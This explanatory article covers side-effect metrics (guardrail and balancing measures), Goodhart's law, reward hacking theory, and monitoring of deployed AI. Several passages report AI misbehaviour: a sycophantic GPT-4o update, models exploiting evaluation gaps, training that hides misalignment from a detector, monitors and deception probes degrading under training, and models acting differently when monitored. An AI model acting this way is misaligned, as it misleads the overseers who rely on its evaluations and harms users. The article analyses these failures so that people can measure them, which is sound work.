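# Side-effect metrics: measuring harms that a main objective does not capture

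## What a side-effect metric is

A side-effect metric is a measurement tracked alongside a system's main objective to detect harm that the objective does not measure. Software companies, hospitals and drug developers all use such metrics, usually under other names. People need these metrics when they try to improve a system by raising one number, because any single number leaves things out, and a change that raises it can make those things worse.

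In an invented example, an online retailer runs an automated assistant that answers customers' written questions about orders and refunds. The retailer receives 10,000 of these questions, or tickets, each month. The assistant closes 6,000 by itself, and human staff handle the rest. The retailer then retrains the assistant to close a larger share of tickets without a human. A month later, the assistant closes 7,000, raising the share from 60% to 70%.

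The share of tickets closed is the retailer's primary objective, the quantity it trains, tunes or rewards a system or team to improve. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. The retailer wants customers' problems to be solved but cannot measure this directly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) formalizes the distinction. A decision-maker has a goal, G, which assigns a value to every possible state of the world, but does not know enough to act on G. The decision-maker instead acts on a measured quantity, M, for instance by accepting only states in which M reaches some threshold. M may track G well enough at first, but selecting hard for M can weaken the relationship between them.

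Real companies count closed tickets in ways that allow such a gap. Intercom, which sells a support assistant called Fin, charges its business clients $0.99 for each "resolution". It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, and also when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as an "assumed resolution", unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Under that wording, the resolution still counts if the customer gives up and phones the shop instead. The rule makes some sense, because many customers who get what they need leave without saying so, but it counts customers who gave up in the same way.

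### What the share of closed tickets leaves out

Suppose that the retailer now looks behind its 70%. Staff take 100 questions with known answers and rewrite each in other words, keeping the meaning. The retrained assistant gets 90 of the originals right and 78 of the rewritten ones. This is brittleness: failure under small or ordinary changes to the input or setting that should not matter. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) measures it as a difference:

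Δ = accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the reworded questions

For the retailer, Δ is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A net figure like this can understate how much correctness depends on wording, because rewording sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If, out of 100 questions, rewording makes 15 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, accuracy drops by only 12 points even though 18 answers changed between right and wrong. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same idea to smaller changes too, such as stray spaces and line breaks.

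Next, the retailer splits its tickets by language, with 9,000 in English and 1,000 in Spanish. Before the retraining, the assistant closed 60% in each language. It now closes 72% of the English tickets and 52% of the Spanish ones, or 6,480 and 520, which add up to the same 7,000 as in the overall result. Reporting performance separately for each group of people or cases is called disaggregated evaluation. Without it, the retailer would not know that the assistant now closes a smaller share of tickets from customers who write in Spanish.

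The assistant's explanations have changed too. It used to quote the relevant clause of the returns policy when it refused a refund. Customers tended to argue about the clause, which kept tickets open, so each round of retraining has made the replies a little shorter and firmer. After several rounds, a supervisor cannot tell from a refusal whether it follows the policy. This is quality erosion, the gradual loss of a valued property while the primary objective holds steady or improves. Here, the lost property is that a supervisor could check the answer. No single round looks alarming, and a team will notice the trend only if it measures the same property in the same way each time.

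Finally, the assistant passes work to other people. Before the retraining, staff spent ten minutes on each of the 4,000 tickets that reached them, or 40,000 minutes a month. Now only 3,000 tickets reach them, but each takes twelve minutes because staff first have to correct what the assistant told the customer. Another 1,000 customers phone about tickets that the assistant has already closed, and each call takes nine minutes. The total is now 36,000 plus 9,000, or 45,000 minutes, so staff do an eighth more work even though the assistant closes more tickets. This is burden shifting, which means saving time or effort at one point in a process by requiring more of it at another point or from other people. Neither total includes the time that customers spend waiting on the phone.

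The accuracy gap, the split by language, the share of refusals that a supervisor can check, and the staff minutes are all side-effect metrics for the team that trains the assistant. Whether a measurement is a side-effect metric depends on what a particular team uses it for. Staff minutes, for example, may well be the main objective of the manager who runs the phone line.

AI researchers use the term in much the same way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares methods of steering, which alter a language model's behaviour by changing its internal activity as it runs. It ranks the methods by how much each one degrades the model on a set of "side-effect metrics". One metric measures false refusals, where the model refuses a harmless request. The paper ranks the methods on each metric as well as overall, because an overall score may hide a loss on one metric.

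Where someone takes a measurement can matter as much as the choice of measurement. The monitoring surface of a side-effect metric is the people, inputs, stage of work and time that the measurement covers. If the retailer records staff minutes only at the chat desk, it finds 36,000 and reports a saving of a tenth, but if it includes the phone line, it finds 45,000 and reports a loss. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly, for everything around an AI system in use that may need watching. They point out that this surface grows when an organisation embeds a model in a larger workflow, as the retailer has done.

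A side-effect metric also covers only a harm that somebody thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated pipeline meant to address this limitation. It proposes ways a model's behaviour may have changed, then tests each proposal. Researchers do not have to list the changes beforehand, but they still choose the prompts on which the pipeline looks for them.

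### The same idea in other fields

Internet companies often test a change by giving it to a random share of their users and comparing those users with the rest, which is called an A/B test. A side-effect metric in these tests is called a guardrail metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules used at the streaming company Spotify. A success metric is one that the team aims to improve, while a guardrail metric must not worsen by more than a stated amount, the non-inferiority margin. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail, in case the extra music displaces podcasts. Spotify also checks whether a change has made any success metric worse.

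Hospitals use balancing measures to track side effects. Lloyd's *Family of Measures*, a training video from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, uses the example of a hospital that aims to cut inpatient falls by 20% within twelve months. The number of falls is the outcome measure. Process measures track the work meant to reduce falls, such as the share of patients whom staff properly assess for fall risk on arrival. Balancing measures check whether the effort has disturbed another part of the system. For instance, a ward could prevent falls by keeping patients in bed, and a record of how much patients walk would reveal this. Lloyd's own example of a balancing measure is the number of admissions. If admissions drop, falls will probably drop too, whatever the nurses do. So a balancing measure may also help rule out another explanation for success. Product teams can mostly rely on the comparison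 group in an A/B test for that.

Lloyd regards balancing measures as useful but not always necessary. Drug developers, however, have to measure harms. Their trials pair efficacy endpoints, which measure whether a treatment works, with safety endpoints, which Schultzberg and colleagues treat as the counterpart of guardrail metrics. In its 1998 guidance on clinical trial statistics, the US drug regulator, the FDA, tells investigators to report all adverse events, whether or not anyone considers them related to the drug, because the range of possible adverse effects is very large and some are unforeseeable. Product teams monitor a narrower range of effects, partly because of the number of users a test requires. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that each added guardrail requires more users to keep the same chance of detecting damage.

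An alternative to separate metrics is to combine everything that matters into a single score, which product experimenters call an overall evaluation criterion. Its advantage is that the weights determine in advance what to do when one outcome improves and another worsens. Schultzberg and colleagues object that designing such a score takes long research and broad agreement inside a company, and that people find a score with many components hard to interpret. A combined score also lets gains offset losses. In the retailer's case, English tickets outnumber Spanish ones nine to one, so the retrained assistant would pass under almost any weighting by volume. Separate metrics keep the loss visible, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

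### Raising an alarm, blocking a release, proving harm

The retailer can use the rise in staff minutes as a reason to investigate, as a reason to withhold the retrained assistant, or as some of the evidence that the assistant has harmed someone. Withholding the assistant usually requires stronger evidence than investigating does, and proving harm requires stronger evidence still.

A metric used as an alarm only needs to be reliable enough to make checking its alerts worthwhile. The FDA accepts statistical tests for this purpose, as a "flagging device" that investigators run across a large number of safety variables to find differences that deserve attention. Such tests will often raise false alarms. Someone who tests 100 variables that the drug does not affect, at the usual 5% level, should expect about five flags by chance. These false alarms are tolerable. One about staff minutes would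 take the retailer an afternoon of reading transcripts to check, and the FDA usually considers missing a real difference the greater concern in safety work.

Blocking a release deprives people of its benefits, so the retailer needs to know that the retrained assistant caused the extra minutes. Comparing one month with the next can't show this, because call volumes also rise in the holiday season. A better test would assign incoming tickets at random to the old or new assistant over the same weeks, with a limit on extra staff time agreed beforehand. The test also needs enough data, because finding no problems in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. If staff review 50 conversations and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. For this reason, the FDA prefers confidence intervals, which give the range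 of values compatible with the data, when investigators want to show that a drug has no "clinically unacceptable differences" in safety from its comparator.

A bad result on a side-effect metric doesn't necessarily rule out a change. When a guardrail metric worsens at Spotify, the team judges the trade-off and may decide that the gain outweighs the loss.

Some organisations deliberately require less evidence to block a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and that the company began to withdraw within days of releasing it. Some expert testers had reported beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations and the A/B test looked good, and the release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI did have evaluations for certain other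 kinds of misbehaviour, but had used them more to follow progress than to stop a launch, so they served at most as alarms. It has since committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when the A/B test looks good. A tester's unease doesn't prove that users were harmed, but blocking on it is defensible when a delay would do little harm and the possible damage from launching is serious. The evidence needed for a block therefore depends on the consequences of wrongly blocking a launch and of wrongly allowing one.

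To prove harm, someone has to show that the change caused the metric to move and that the movement left people worse off. The FDA asks that specific claims about a drug's comparative safety rest on confirmatory trials, with evidence similar to that for efficacy claims, but acknowledges that such trials usually don't provide conclusive safety information. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which covers suspected side effects of medicines already on the market, divides the assessment into stages. A signal is information that suggests a possible causal link and is likely enough to justify checking. Reviewers first validate the signal by checking that the documents contain enough evidence to warrant further analysis. A regulator may then confirm it, but confirmation only sends the signal on for investigation at European level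 and "does not imply that a causal relationship has been established". The full assessment of all available evidence comes later.

According to the European Medicines Agency, factors that strengthen a signal include a plausible mechanism, a lack of alternative causes, and a reaction that stops when the patient stops taking the drug or returns when the patient resumes it. The retailer could look for the same pattern by restoring the old assistant for two weeks and checking whether the phone calls subside. Even a clear result would not show whether staff minutes have construct validity as a measure of harm, meaning whether they measure the burden on staff or something else. Minutes may rise because staff have begun to take more care over each call.

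### Kinds of evidence

Evaluators need different kinds of evidence to decide where to look for damage, detect it, trace its cause and establish who bears it, because no single method can do all four.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | The question in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why should improving this objective damage something else, and where? | What does "closed" leave out, and how hard does the retraining push on it? |
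| Interviews and workshops | What do experienced practitioners watch, and how do they choose it? | What do support staff already complain about? |
| Controlled comparisons of a model before and after a change | Did the change alter the model's behaviour on the same inputs? | Does the new assistant fail on more reworded questions than the old one? |
| Tests of human understanding | Can people still follow and check the output? | Can a supervisor tell why the assistant refused a refund? |
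| Breakdowns by group | Who bears a loss that the average hides? | Do Spanish-writing customers get worse service? |
| Randomised tests on live products | Does releasing the change cause the metric to move among real users? | Do customers who get the new assistant telephone more often? |
| Field studies | Where do work and cost go once people rely on the system? | Who now spends the extra 5,000 minutes, and on what? |

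Some tests of human understanding measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. The retailer would probably start with theory and its own support staff, because it cannot measure everything and needs some reason to expect more damage in one place than another.

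## Theory: why improving one measure can damage what it omits

Economists have studied this problem in pay schemes. If an employer pays only for the measurable part of a job, workers may neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens and how the employer should respond, and later theorists applied the same reasoning to AI systems. A team can use these models to predict where to expect damage before measuring any, although each model holds only under certain conditions.

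### Paying for one part of a job

In the 1991 model, a principal hires an agent to do work that has several parts. The agent chooses how much effort to give each part and bears the burden of that effort. The principal sees only noisy measurements of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The bonus makes the agent work harder, but it also makes the agent's income depend partly on luck. It also draws effort towards whatever it rewards, an effect that models with a single task leave out.

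Take a school that considers paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not creative thinking. The best bonus rate rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for creative thinking. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one raises the teacher's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra effort on creative thinking raises the cost of further effort on it. If an hour of test preparation takes an hour from creative thinking, C₁₂ equals C₂₂. If B₁ also equals B₂, the whole expression is zero, and the school should pay no bonus. But if teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative, and the best bonus is larger than it would be if only test scores mattered.

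Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when a worker can shift effort freely between the tasks and the job has no value unless the unmeasured task is done. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which is plausible for teachers. For an AI system, the counterpart would be good behaviour that earlier training has already produced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw the same lesson for AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A designer may need to reward a self-driving car for speed less strongly than is technically possible, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has some influence. Sometimes the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward entirely.

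Another solution is to divide the work. One employee takes the tasks that are easy to measure and earns a strong bonus, while another takes the rest for flat pay. The retailer could similarly train its assistant hard on order-tracking questions, whose answers are easy to check, and leave refund disputes to staff.

Some evidence from the electronics industry fits the model. The best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force, rather than using independent agents on commission, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This supports the model as an account of how firms choose contracts, but it does not show how much damage a badly chosen bonus does.

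### An objective that covers only some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system acting for people who care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. The system's objective includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the system keeps improving its objective and eventually reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any of it were left, the system could still trade it for more of something in the objective.

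The simplest case has two attributes and one reward. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between attributes a and b, and the value to everyone concerned is √a + √b. Each extra unit of effort on the same attribute then adds less value than the one before.

| What the reward covers | a | b | Measured part, √a | Total value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b equally | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
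| a only | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| a in full, b at half weight | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |

When the reward covers only a, the measured part, √a, rises by 41% while the total falls by 29%, so anyone who looked only at √a would call this a success. Giving b even half its proper weight recovers most of the loss and leaves the total 5% below the best possible.

The total can't fall below 10 here, because b stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which value can fall without limit. First, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if the system pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to hold when further gains in an attribute bring less and less value for the resources they use. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

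The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Suppose b is a balance that can go into debt and counts one for one, so that the value is √a + b. Effort on a and the balance b must still add up to 100. The reward covers only a, so the agent pushes b to its floor. If the floor is zero, the value is 10, as before. If it is −300, the agent raises a to 400 and the value is 20 − 300, or −280. If it is −800, the value is −770, even though the measured part has tripled from 10 to 30. Some real attributes have a floor, such as the explanation in a reply, which can only be lost completely. Others can keep getting worse, as when a company's legal liabilities grow.

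The damage may also come late. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Rewarding the system for only the first two raises total value at first, then lowers it as variety and well-being continue to decline. A check in the first few weeks could therefore find an overall gain.

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. This is difficult because designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they have not listed. A guardrail metric applies the same idea to a single listed attribute, usually with some tolerance for small changes.

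The other remedy is for people to intervene at regular intervals, by switching the system off or giving it a new objective. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and people would have to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes that the system wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to gain something in its objective. People can then reward whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and change the list as the world changes. At the 80/20 split in the table, one more unit of b is worth twice as much as one more unit of a, so people would switch the reward to b and stop at 50/50. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

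Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, people reward only the attributes that are most and least valuable at the margin, and the system holds all the others fixed. Under some further assumptions, this process converges to the best possible outcome. But people must know each time what every attribute is currently worth, including those outside the objective, and side-effect metrics can supply only part of that knowledge.

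### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

An AI system is said to hack its reward when it scores well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing what its designers wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some of this is unavoidable, whatever the training method. Their main result rests on four axioms:

- The quality of the output has at least two dimensions.
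- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.

In this model, the agent acts as if it were partly following the evaluation and partly pursuing what the designer values. The evaluation's share is λ, a number between 0 and 1, so an omitted dimension carries only 1 − λ of its true weight. In the two-attribute example, a λ of one half gives b half its weight and produces the same 80/20 split. The agent puts less effort into the omitted dimensions than the designer would choose, and the total value is lower than it could have been.

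The axioms exclude a task with only one dimension of quality, an agent that ignores its evaluation, and an evaluation that covers everything, which the paper describes as possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a proof. The model requires λ to be above zero, so it also excludes an agent that has fully adopted the designer's values. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can degrade its own evaluation, and the paper offers only conjectures about that case.

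The theorem alone does not predict that a side-effect metric will get worse, because it compares the agent with an ideal rather than with the agent's earlier performance. If the agent's budget doubles to 200 in the half-weight case, b rises from 20 to 40, although the ideal would now be 100. A more capable model can therefore score better on an omitted quality and still fall short of the ideal.

Wang and Huang also consider the objection that a single judge could read the whole output and give it one overall score. They reply that one score is one dimension of feedback, which leaves every other dimension uncontrolled. This reply is weak, because if the judge's score were exactly √a + √b, an agent that maximised it would choose the even split. A single score is enough if it responds correctly to every quality, but a judge that gives such a score is difficult to build in practice.

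The paper's most practical proposal is a distortion index, which divides a quality's weight in the agent's behaviour by its true weight. According to the paper, an agent with equal returns on every quality over-invests in any quality that the evaluation weights above its true value, but this does not follow when total effort is fixed. Suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1, with square-root returns and a λ of one half. The evaluation gives the first a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 3, and omits the third. The agent then divides 100 units of effort into about 22, 73 and 5, while the ideal is about 33 each. The first quality gets a third less effort than it should, even though the evaluation over-rewards it. A team may therefore need a side-effect metric for a quality that its objective already includes.

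A fifth axiom supports a second result, about agents that use tools such as search engines and databases. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the next. If every pair matters, 10 tools add 55 qualities and 100 tools add 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the first set and 10% of the second. These percentages count every quality equally, but most of the 5,050 may hardly matter. To test the result, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities left out of its evaluation.

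### Which side effect to expect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four mechanisms. Each mechanism makes some kinds of damage more likely than others, though Manheim and Garrabrant do not connect the mechanisms to particular side effects.

The regressional mechanism comes from noise. Picking the highest scorer means picking partly for luck. If luck and true quality vary equally and follow bell curves, a version that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points better. The gain is smaller than it looks, but nothing has necessarily got worse. The right check is to measure the same thing again on new cases.

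In the extremal mechanism, a proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. This predicts brittleness, because the system has moved into situations where nobody checked that the proxy tracks the goal. It also predicts worse results for groups that were rare in the original data.

Language models trained on human preferences are the best-known case. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that early in training, a high score goes with real quality. Stronger optimisation pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. *Evaluation Blindness*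 (Bajaj, 2026) summarises earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, which found that past a certain distance from the starting model, the reward kept rising while quality by an independent standard fell. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for that distance. The penalty resembles the first remedy above, except that it limits all change, both good and bad.

The causal mechanism operates when someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which raises scores on two tests but makes each score a weaker predictor of the other. Repeating interventions like this many times is likely to erode quality. The retailer's increasingly firm refusals fit this pattern because they closed more tickets whether or not the answers had improved.

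Lastly, the adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. The side effect to look for is burden shifting. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on the share of closed tickets has a reason to send difficult customers to the phone line, where their problems count against somebody else.

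### Where the arguments weaken

In all the economic models, improving a measured quality damages an unmeasured one only if the two compete for a scarce resource. When the retailer refuses a request, a shorter reply has less room to quote the returns policy, so pressure for brevity should damage the explanation. It is much less clear that closing more tickets competes with handling stray spaces in a customer's question. If a team cannot name the scarce resource, it has little theoretical reason to expect a loss.

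The arguments also weaken when qualities improve together. In the two-attribute example, suppose that each unit of effort on a also adds a quarter of a unit to b. Rewarding a alone now gives √100 + √25, or 15.0, while the best possible total is 15.3, so the loss drops from 29% to less than 2%. With a spillover of half a unit, the loss disappears, because putting all effort into a is the best choice. Wang and Huang accept that correlated qualities reduce the distortion, but this result is a counterexample to their claim that some under-investment persists unless the correlation is perfect.

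Developers cannot tell from theory how large the spillover is in a particular model. Careful reasoning might make an assistant both more accurate and easier to follow, or it might make its answers longer and harder to check. Developers have to measure the model before and after a change to find out.

### When a side-effect metric becomes a target

If theory predicts that b will suffer, the obvious response is to measure b and set a minimum for it. In the two-attribute example, if b may not fall below 40, an agent rewarded only for a settles at a = 60 and b = 40. The total is then 14.07, almost the best possible.

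This assumes that b is measured accurately. Suppose instead that one unit of effort on appearances adds four units to measured b and nothing to real b. The agent can meet the limit with 10 units of effort on appearances and give the other 90 to a. The total is then 9.5, which is worse than the 10 the agent would have produced with no limit, even though the dashboard shows both a and b as fine.

If designers include a side-effect metric in the objective, whether as a reward or as a limit, it becomes a target itself. Keeping it separate preserves more of its value as a warning but does nothing by itself to prevent damage.

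*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about testing whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, gives a numerical argument for keeping such a metric out of training. Suppose that only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If developers use the test only at the end and discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train the model to pass, and a misaligned model can learn to do so with only a small change, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training makes the misalignment undetectable instead of removing it.

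Discarding models is expensive, however, because only 18 in 100 pass, so developers should expect to train between five and six for each one they keep. The test can also do little, according to the essay. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects any fixed rule. Training on a test usually makes the test less informative, but it may produce more good models. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, developers would be better off than with the 50% they get by reserving the test, even if the test then gave no information. The reply also points out that successive attempts are not independent, because they come from the same research community and often differ only in a few settings.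 Each failure is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes the middle position that developers should decide which proxies to train on and which to reserve for evaluation.

### How long a held-out metric stays held out

A metric that is kept out of training can still be optimised if it is used to choose which model to release. Suppose the retailer trains 20 versions of its assistant, each of which would get 78% of reworded questions right in the long run. It tests each version on 100 questions and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions make their mistakes independently, that score will be about 85%, even though no version was trained on those questions. On a fresh set of questions, the released version would score about 78%.

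This selection can also happen across organisations. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes how researchers copy settings that did well on a shared test set, and so unintentionally tune their own models to it.

The practical importance of this problem is less clear than the theory suggests. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images rather than from years of selecting models on the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

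This is only partly reassuring for side-effect metrics. Those benchmarks contain thousands of images, whereas a team may check a hundred reworded questions. Most people who reused the benchmarks were also not trying to exploit them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies deliberate attacks on leaderboards that report several criteria. It finds that a leaderboard that lets users weight the criteria as they like can leak information about the test set in every round. This limits the usual explanation for safe reuse, which is that people respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best.

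The simplest precaution is to choose a version using one set of cases and report its results on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes doing this repeatedly, splitting the same pool of questions differently each time and averaging the results. The retailer could also set a pass mark in advance and accept the first version that reaches it, because picking the highest-scoring version favors lucky results more strongly.

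None of these precautions helps if training on one metric damages another that developers never used. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments in which training models against a monitor, a second language model used to detect misbehaviour, sometimes degraded a separate probe for deception. Training against the probe also sometimes degraded the monitor. The two presumably respond to some of the same features. Developers who rely on a reserved metric therefore need a theoretical or experimental reason to think it still works after training.

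## Interviews and workshops: how practitioners choose what to watch

Theory predicts damage where two qualities compete for a scarce resource, but an outsider can't learn from it what is scarce on a particular hospital ward or support desk. The people who work there often know. Healthcare has the most developed research on how such people choose what to measure. In *Balancing measures or a balanced accounting of improvement impact*, Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues (2018) spent about an hour interviewing each of 15 experts in healthcare improvement on balancing measures. They then ran two focus groups with 24 people, including two of the interviewees. The participants included improvement advisers, clinicians, academics, social care managers, policymakers and patient representatives, and 32 of the 37 came from Scotland, where the National Health Service runs several national improvement programmes.

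### Rarely used, and mostly for losses already expected

Most participants thought balancing measures were important but said few programmes use them. One policymaker described a safety programme with 49 pages of measures, of which probably two or three were balancing measures.

Published studies show much the same pattern. Toma and colleagues cite a review of 121 hospital projects to reduce falls and catheter infections, only one of which measured any unintended consequence. In a review of 34 projects to improve surgery, none reported any. Some teams may have measured side effects and left the bad results out of their papers, so actual practice could be better than these figures show, though the policymaker's 49 pages suggest it is not much better.

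Asked for examples, participants usually began with losses that a team could foresee. A programme to shorten hospital stays, for instance, may track readmissions, because patients who go home too early tend to come back. But participants also described effects that nobody had planned for, some of them welcome. Toma and colleagues sorted all these effects into a grid, shown here with published examples that they cite:

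| | Expected before the change | Discovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | **Goal:** children with sickle cell disease get pain relief sooner in the emergency department | **Pleasant surprise:** doctors order fewer blood tests for newborns, and infected babies get antibiotics earlier, not later as staff had feared |
| Undesirable | **Trade-off:** giving the children a nasal painkiller first might delay their later intravenous doses | **Unpleasant surprise:** a new antibiotic regimen for surgery, meant to prevent one infection, injures patients' kidneys |

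A team usually accepts a trade-off because it believes the loss will be smaller than the gain. Measuring the trade-off tests that belief. In the sickle cell project, the team recorded the average time from a child's arrival to the second intravenous dose, where the delay would have appeared.

Unexpected side effects are harder to catch, and they can be serious enough to end a programme. The kidney injuries led to a national policy change that stopped the new regimen for orthopaedic patients. Another team withdrew a computer alert that stopped doctors from prescribing two interacting drugs together, because it delayed needed treatment. Toma and colleagues therefore recommend an "improvement pause", a planned break some time after the change, when the team stops pursuing its goal and looks for effects it did not predict.

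Whether an effect counts as expected depends on whom the researchers ask. *The unintended consequences of combining equity measures with performance-based financing in Burkina Faso*, a study that used a similar grid, counted a consequence as anticipated if the programme's written guides addressed it. The guides were sometimes vague, and people who write such guides do not always disclose the drawbacks they know about. Staff may already know about an effect that surprises the planners, which is a good reason to ask staff before the change begins.

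### What a larger panel agreed on

The same research group then tested its ideas on more people. *A balanced approach to identifying, prioritising and evaluating all potential consequences* (Toma, Dreischulte and colleagues, 2019) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see how the others answered, and then answer again. The researchers reached 170 people by email, of whom 72 completed the first round and 60 completed both. Panellists rated each statement on a five-point scale, and the researchers declared consensus when at least 80% chose "very important" or "extremely important".

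All 60 panellists gave one of those two ratings to measuring the goal, as did 95% for trade-offs, 90% for unpleasant surprises, and 70% for pleasant surprises, which fell short of consensus. The panel also agreed that serious or moderate harm to patients deserves a proper evaluation, as does heavy or moderate extra work for staff, whether in the team making the change or in other services. It did not reach consensus on any consequence of low severity. One policymaker warned that severity can look different from outside, because an extra minute per task may disrupt a clinician's whole schedule.

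The panel's answers on whom to involve are less consistent with its concern about workload:

| Who should take part | Identifying consequences | Choosing which to evaluate | Carrying out the evaluation | Interpreting the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical teams delivering the care | 100% | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Managers of that care | 80% | 83% | 75% | 78% |
| Patients or carers | 83% | 70% | 58% | 56% |
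| Improvement advisers | 61% | 71% | 73% | 91% |
| Clinical teams outside the target area | 66% | 55% | 48% | 40% |

Almost all panellists (95%) wanted to evaluate heavy extra work for other services, but only 66% thought it very important to ask clinical teams outside the target area what the consequences might be. Those teams are among the first to notice burden shifting. The panel's make-up may partly explain this result, since nearly half its members were academics and at most three were patients, carers or representatives of service users.

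The two studies are good evidence of what experienced people do and recommend, at least in Scotland, but weak evidence that the recommendations work. This is mainly because neither study compared programmes that used balancing measures with similar ones that did not, so they can't show whether the measures prevent harm. The agreement is also not fully independent, because the researchers invited everyone they had approached for the first study to join the second, and built the questionnaire around their own grid. Of the 60 panellists, 29 had less than two years' experience of using balancing measures, and 20 of those had none.

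### Monitoring AI systems in use

AI developers and the organisations that use their systems have described similar difficulties. For the report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal agencies, with 33 attendees, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of an AI consortium that NIST runs. They also reviewed 87 papers. They drafted a set of monitoring categories from the first 23 papers, with some help from language models, and revised it after the workshops. The final version has six categories:

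| Category | Question | A difficulty from the workshops or papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Evaluators often lack reliable correct answers to check live outputs against |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Computing bills leave out human labour and other indirect costs |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good, and can people see how the system works? | Evaluators know little about how people change their behaviour as they use a system |
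| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | A harm may be spread across thousands of people and invisible in any one case |

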